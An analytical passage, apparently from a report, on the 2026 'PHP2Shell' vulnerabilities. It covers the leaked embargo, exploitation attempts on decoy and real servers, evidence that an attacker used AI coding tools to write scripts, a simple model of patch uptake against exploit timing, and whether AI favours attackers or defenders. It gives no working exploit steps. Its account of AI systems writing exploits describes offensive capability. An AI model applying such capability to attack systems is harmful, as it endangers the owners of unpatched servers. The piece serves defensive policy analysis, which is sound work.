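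The developers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but news of them leaked two days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the leak to someone who did not know about the restrictions. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. On the morning of the release, a software distributor published the repaired version early, which gave attackers a chance to study it before most users could install it.

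Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The attempts began before the leak, on 17 October according to Arghire's (2026) *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

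The clearest evidence of a successful attack came on 24 October, when intruders ran commands on three decoy servers set up by a security specialist. The decoys' settings made the attack easier than it would be on many real servers. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed both flaws as exploited, without naming victims or giving evidence (Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

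The Israeli security company Dream made the more serious claim that a suspected Chinese group took over 25 real servers on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes Dream's evidence that the attacker used AI. Claude Code was installed on the attacker's system, which also had access to DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that a model had helped write them.

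This evidence fits AI-assisted tool-writing better than an autonomous attack. The attacker narrowed the targets to four countries and 240 systems, then ran a prepared program against the whole list. An AI agent could have made some of those choices, but Dream's evidence doesn't show that one did.

In another case, Palo Alto Networks described an apparent AI agent inside a European government agency after a PHP2Shell attack. The company later withdrew the link to PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

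Nobody had reported mass exploitation by late October, judging by the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The attack proved harder than many had feared, so some of the shutdowns were probably unnecessary. But nobody could have known that on 21 October, and the shutdowns and rapid repairs may have helped limit the damage, so the small number of known victims is weak evidence that people overreacted.

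The repairs also continued for weeks. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, and one of these fixes completed a partial repair from October (Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days after that report, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened a similar route of attack.

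### The race between patching and attack

A fix protects a website only after its owner installs it, and releasing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. AI can help them compare the versions and write an exploit faster. The attack system that Google found in November did both without human help.

Suppose 20% of the systems running a program never get a fix. Of the others, half of those still unprotected install it in each period, either a week or two days. The share that an attacker can still hit depends on when the first working exploit appears:

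| Working exploit appears after | Still exposed, if the period is a week | Still exposed, if the period is two days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 25% | 20% |
| 1 week | 60% | 27% |
| 3 days | 79% | 48% |

If AI cuts the time to a working exploit from four weeks to three days, owners who are slow to install the fix go from mostly safe to mostly exposed. Installing it sooner helps, but can't protect the 20% of systems that never get it.

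In the PHP case, the confirmed attack on the decoys came three days after PHP's developers released the fixes. The developers had known about the danger for 71 days before the release, but website owners had no such advance warning. Finding a flaw before attackers do gives developers time to write a fix, but most of that advantage can disappear on the day they release it.

The share of systems that never get a fix may also be much higher than 20%. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get one. A separate count found that at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP use versions so old that the developers no longer fix them. Some of those systems may not be vulnerable.

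### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

A software maker can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Restricted releases such as Project Glasswing also give defenders the strongest models first. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually find nearly all of them. Anthropic expects new models to make software far more secure in the long run. In one encouraging case, a strong model found almost no flaws in curl.

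PHP is a less encouraging example. After months of audits by several firms, its developers still had seven critical flaws to fix in November. Finding flaws also helps only if someone has time to deal with them. The PHP security team has published 15 vulnerabilities since July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A team member has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*).

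Attackers have fewer people to satisfy than defenders, since their exploit doesn't have to be compatible with anyone's software. They need only one exploitable flaw, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. They can also wait for a fix and study it to learn how to exploit the flaw. Restricting a model's release gives defenders only a temporary head start, since open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones.

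The clearest jump Epoch AI found was in models' ability to exploit flaws. This gives attackers a skill that used to require rare expertise, but it also helps defenders decide what to fix first. A convincing exploit in 2024 might have saved the PHP team two years of indecision. Defenders still have to fix the flaw and get the fix installed, however, while an attacker can use a working exploit immediately.

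Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore probably depends on who maintains the software. Makers of browsers and other programs that update themselves can get fixes to users within days, so they benefit from finding flaws faster. Owners of old servers, or of equipment that nobody updates, benefit little and face attackers who can write exploits faster. The danger is likely to grow first for these owners, even if software as a whole becomes safer. Google counted a jump in exploited zero-days in August, which would fit a short-run gain for attackers, but this is a single month's figure.
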